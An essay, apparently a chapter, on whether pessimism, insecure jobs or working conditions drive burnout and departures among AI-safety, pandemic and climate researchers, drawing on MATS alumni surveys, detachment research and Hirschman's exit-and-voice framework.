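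The first of these people is losing confidence that they can make a difference, apparently because of the job market rather than humanity's prospects. Someone who says "there's nothing I can do" after twenty rejections may be talking about what employers will let her do, though this is easy to mistake for fatalism. A permanent job might change her mind, but an essay about hope probably wouldn't.

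The subject and insecure jobs could both cause strain, and each could make the other's effect worse. A researcher whose grant ends in March, for example, has reason to work all weekend both to protect her career and to help prevent extinction. A study could separate the two causes by comparing people in the same laboratory who do the same work but disagree about the danger. If the subject is to blame, those who expect a catastrophe should be under more strain than their colleagues. If insecure jobs are to blame, people on short contracts should be under more strain whatever they expect.

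### How many stay

Surveys of former trainees come closer to recording what people do. In 2024, 72 people who had gone through the first four MATS programmes, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, answered a MATS survey. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

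The 78% retention figure covers only the 46% of former participants who replied. It represents 56 people, and there were about 157 former participants in all. The true share doing alignment research could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who had left the field presumably had less reason to answer, so the true share is probably below 78%, but nobody can tell how far below.

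More recent figures have similar problems. In its invitation to apply for summer 2026, MATS says about 80% of its alumni are now in AI safety, but the invitation is an advertisement for the programme. An unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, with 123 respondents, describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. Checking online profiles would avoid this skew. Someone who did so for more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, found a similar share still in AI safety, but he judged by eye what counted as AI safety and called the results directional.

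People who are still in the field can be in very different situations. In a follow-up of only 18 people, five months after they had finished an extended MATS programme, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some related work. A third were pursuing independent research, which could mean having a generous grant and a clear plan or living on dwindling savings.

Some jobs are also hard to classify. Three people covered by the 2024 report eventually said they worked on capabilities, two of them too late to be included in the statistics. One described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and another was helping start-ups that were intended to make AI safer. Whether either of them had left safety work depends on what their tasks achieve, which an employment survey can't measure.

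The figures also cover at most a few years. Most respondents in 2024 had finished their training between one and two and a half years before, and they entered a young and growing field full of people who agreed with them. Staying through a decade of disappointments is harder, and hardly any of them have been in the field long enough to show whether they would. MATS did not ask people how likely they thought a catastrophe was and then check whether the more pessimistic ones left sooner, which would give more direct evidence about pessimism.

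### Forgetting about work in the evening

If so many people can't switch off, it would help to know whether switching off is good for their work. The psychologist Sabine Sonnentag has studied this for more than two decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. She calls it "psychological detachment", which can sound like ceasing to care. But the questionnaire she and Charlotte Fritz published in 2007 measures whether people forget about work, don't think about it at all, and distance themselves from it in their free time, not whether they care what their work achieves.

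The evidence on wellbeing is fairly good. A 2010 study by Sonnentag, Carmen Binnewies and Eva Mojza followed 309 people in human services for a year. Those who switched off less from work at the start became more exhausted. High demands at work also harmed health and engagement more in people who kept thinking about work at home. Because the researchers measured switching off first and exhaustion later, they could at least rule out the simplest reverse explanation, that people can't stop thinking about work only because they are already exhausted.

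In 2010, Fritz and colleagues asked employees how much they switched off from work and asked their co-workers how well they did their jobs. Employees who switched off more had better wellbeing, with no sign of a limit, but co-workers gave the best ratings to those who switched off a moderate amount.

A simple way to describe such a curve is

performance = *a* + *bD* − *cD*²,

where *D* is how much someone switches off and *b* and *c* are positive. Performance rises until *D* reaches *b*/2*c* and then falls. A researcher who can't stop checking the news about DNA screening at midnight is presumably to the left of the peak, so she would do better work if she switched off more. Someone already past the peak would do better by thinking about work a little more.

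This doesn't mean she should care less about whether there is a pandemic, and the falling part of the curve may even be evidence that she shouldn't. Some of the employees who never thought about work after hours may have stopped caring about it, and their co-workers may have noticed. Fritz and colleagues suggest instead that people who switch off entirely need longer to get going again the next day. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't control how much employees switched off or measure how much they cared about what the organisation did.

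Later work by Sonnentag and Jana Kühnel (2016) makes the second explanation more plausible. They found that employees were more engaged on days when they had stopped thinking about work the evening before, and also on days when they had mentally reconnected with it in the morning, for instance by thinking through what they were about to do. The cynic in the pandemic group, who still checks the news at night, could stop thinking about the ministry in the evening and be angry with it again the next morning.

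How people think about work in the evening may matter too. The psychologist Mark Cropley distinguishes trying to solve a problem from dwelling on it while upset. Fatigue mainly accompanies the second, so coming up with ideas for work in the evening is not obviously a bad sign.

All this research concerns jobs in which other people can usually take over the work. It could underestimate the harm done when the only person watching for a particular danger switches off. The solution is to share the work on a rota, as hospitals have long done.

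### Pessimists who carry on

Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they have been giving warnings for decades and governments have mostly done less than they asked. In 2024 the Guardian wrote to all 843 lead authors and review editors it could reach who had worked on Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports since 2018, and 380 replied. Of those, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and only 6% thought warming would stay within the internationally agreed limit of 1.5°C. Many described feeling hopeless, angry or frightened.

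The respondents were clearly pessimistic, yet the typical one was still a working scientist, so pessimism doesn't always make people stop. The survey can't show how often it does, because scientists who had given up before 2018 were not on the list and 463 of the scientists on the list didn't answer. It also recorded expectations and feelings but didn't measure how much work anyone did.

In 2021 Nature surveyed the 233 living scientists who had written an IPCC report on the physical science, and 92 replied. About six in ten expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, and a similar share had felt anxiety, grief or other distress about climate change. Two thirds said they engaged in advocacy, mostly by giving talks or writing. Of those who did, 40% had contacted lawmakers and a quarter had joined demonstrations. Pessimism and advocacy were therefore both common among the respondents,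 but the published figures don't show whether the more pessimistic scientists were more or less active.

The ecologist Camille Parmesan came close to giving up her work on climate change about fifteen years before the Guardian published her story. She had devoted her research life to the subject, felt that it had made no difference, and thought of becoming a nightclub singer. By her account, young activists at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit inspired her to go on. The summit was widely considered a failure, so it is unlikely to have improved her forecast. Her story suggests that seeing other people take up the cause can help someone continue when they doubt that their work achieves anything.

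A much larger survey is consistent with this. Fabian Dablander and colleagues (2024) asked more than 9,000 researchers from many disciplines and countries about climate action. Those who doubted that an action would work tended to be unwilling to take it. Among those already willing, practical obstacles such as a lack of time mattered more. If the same holds for pandemics, biologists who think consultations are pointless need evidence that one has worked, while those who believe in them but never reply need time to respond.

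Research on activists offers a comparison with people who work on long-term risks, and it includes some who stopped, at least for a while. Paul Gorski, who had earlier found a culture of martyrdom in interviews with burnt-out educators, interviewed 17 American animal rights activists with Stacy Lopresti-Goodman and Dallas Rising, and 30 racial justice activists in a separate study (both 2019). All had experienced burnout. The animal rights activists described being acutely sensitive to animal suffering, which supports the view that a painful subject wears people out. But they also blamed infighting, colleagues who treated them badly and organisations that expected endless sacrifice. Interviews can't establish how much each factor contributed, and it may be easier to be angry with a colleague than with factory farming. Still, these activists had every reason to blame the cause itself, so their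 complaints about colleagues and organisations are some evidence that working conditions also contributed to their burnout.

Some activists keep going without much evidence that they are succeeding. Since 1980, members of the Plowshares movement, most of them Catholic pacifists, have broken into military sites, hammered on nuclear weapons or their parts, and gone to prison for it. The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad found that they valued being faithful to their beliefs above being effective, and that close communities helped them persist. Their persistence is an example of blue hope, but people who don't measure themselves by results have less reason to notice if another kind of protest would do more for disarmament.

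### Leaving and speaking up

A person who loses faith in an organisation can leave, or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He used "loyalty" for the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try to change things first. Exit and voice are useful terms here because they describe conduct, which an outsider can usually observe without guessing at anybody's feelings.

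Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him, the company and society to act on their values, and that the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also said he had achieved what he wanted to there, and that he hoped to write and perhaps study poetry.

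Sharma's letter does not suggest that he left because of despair or resignation. He did not call the problem hopeless or say that he had stopped caring. An alumni survey would probably record, correctly, that he had left technical safety work, but its total would not distinguish him from people who had quit for better pay.

In September 2026 NDTV reported that another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had quit before his equity in the company vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up shares is stronger evidence of belief than a survey answer, since people rarely forgo money to make a point they don't believe. But his warning doesn't show how likely he thinks that outcome is, or how much faith he has in political action. His departure adds one person to the number who have left a leading company over the danger, but doesn't show how many people with the same beliefs stayed.

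People who leave a company because they distrust it can keep working on the same risk elsewhere. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to new products, and within weeks he was doing similar research at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he later co-wrote a widely read forecast of where AI development might lead. Both were cynical about OpenAI in the narrow sense that they no longer trusted it, but they kept working on AI risk. Counting their departures as losses to the field would therefore be a mistake.

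Others speak out, as employees of AI companies did in 2026 when they put their names to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter takes a minute, so it is weak evidence of sustained effort, but it can be risky for somebody whose employer is among those addressed. People also weighed that risk when signing an earlier letter. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for a right to warn the public about dangers, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

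Hirschman's account of Nigeria's railways suggests why these departures could be a problem. He noticed that the railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. The customers who minded most about bad service switched first, so nobody was left to complain, and the government covered the railways' losses. Resignations could similarly weaken opposition inside an AI company. Suppose 20 of its researchers would object to releasing a dangerous model, and its managers would reconsider if 15 did. If six of the 20 had already resigned in protest over something else, the remaining 14 could all object and the model would still be released.

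The resignations might still do more good than harm if they alarm a regulator or the public, which depends partly on whether the people who resign say why. Hirschman pointed out that people who leave an organisation that produces a public evil still have to live with that evil. Somebody who leaves an AI company because she thinks it may cause a catastrophe is no safer for having left, so she has as much reason as before to speak up and may be freer to do it.

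But he also saw how loyalty can trap people. An official who disagrees with a disastrous policy tells himself he must stay to prevent something worse. As the policy gets worse, his argument for staying gets stronger, so he never resigns. Sloterdijk's cynic, who thinks others would do the job worse, makes the same argument with less hope. A person can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave and giving the list to a friend who will remind her.

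Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues later added a fourth response to Hirschman's scheme, "neglect", which means staying, saying nothing and letting the work slide. It is the hardest of the four to find in the available data, because people who neglect their work don't resign or sign anything, and may well not complain about trouble switching off. The nihilist in the pandemic group has been neglecting his work since he changed the date on last year's comment, but he could truthfully answer in an alumni survey that he works full-time on preventing pandemics.
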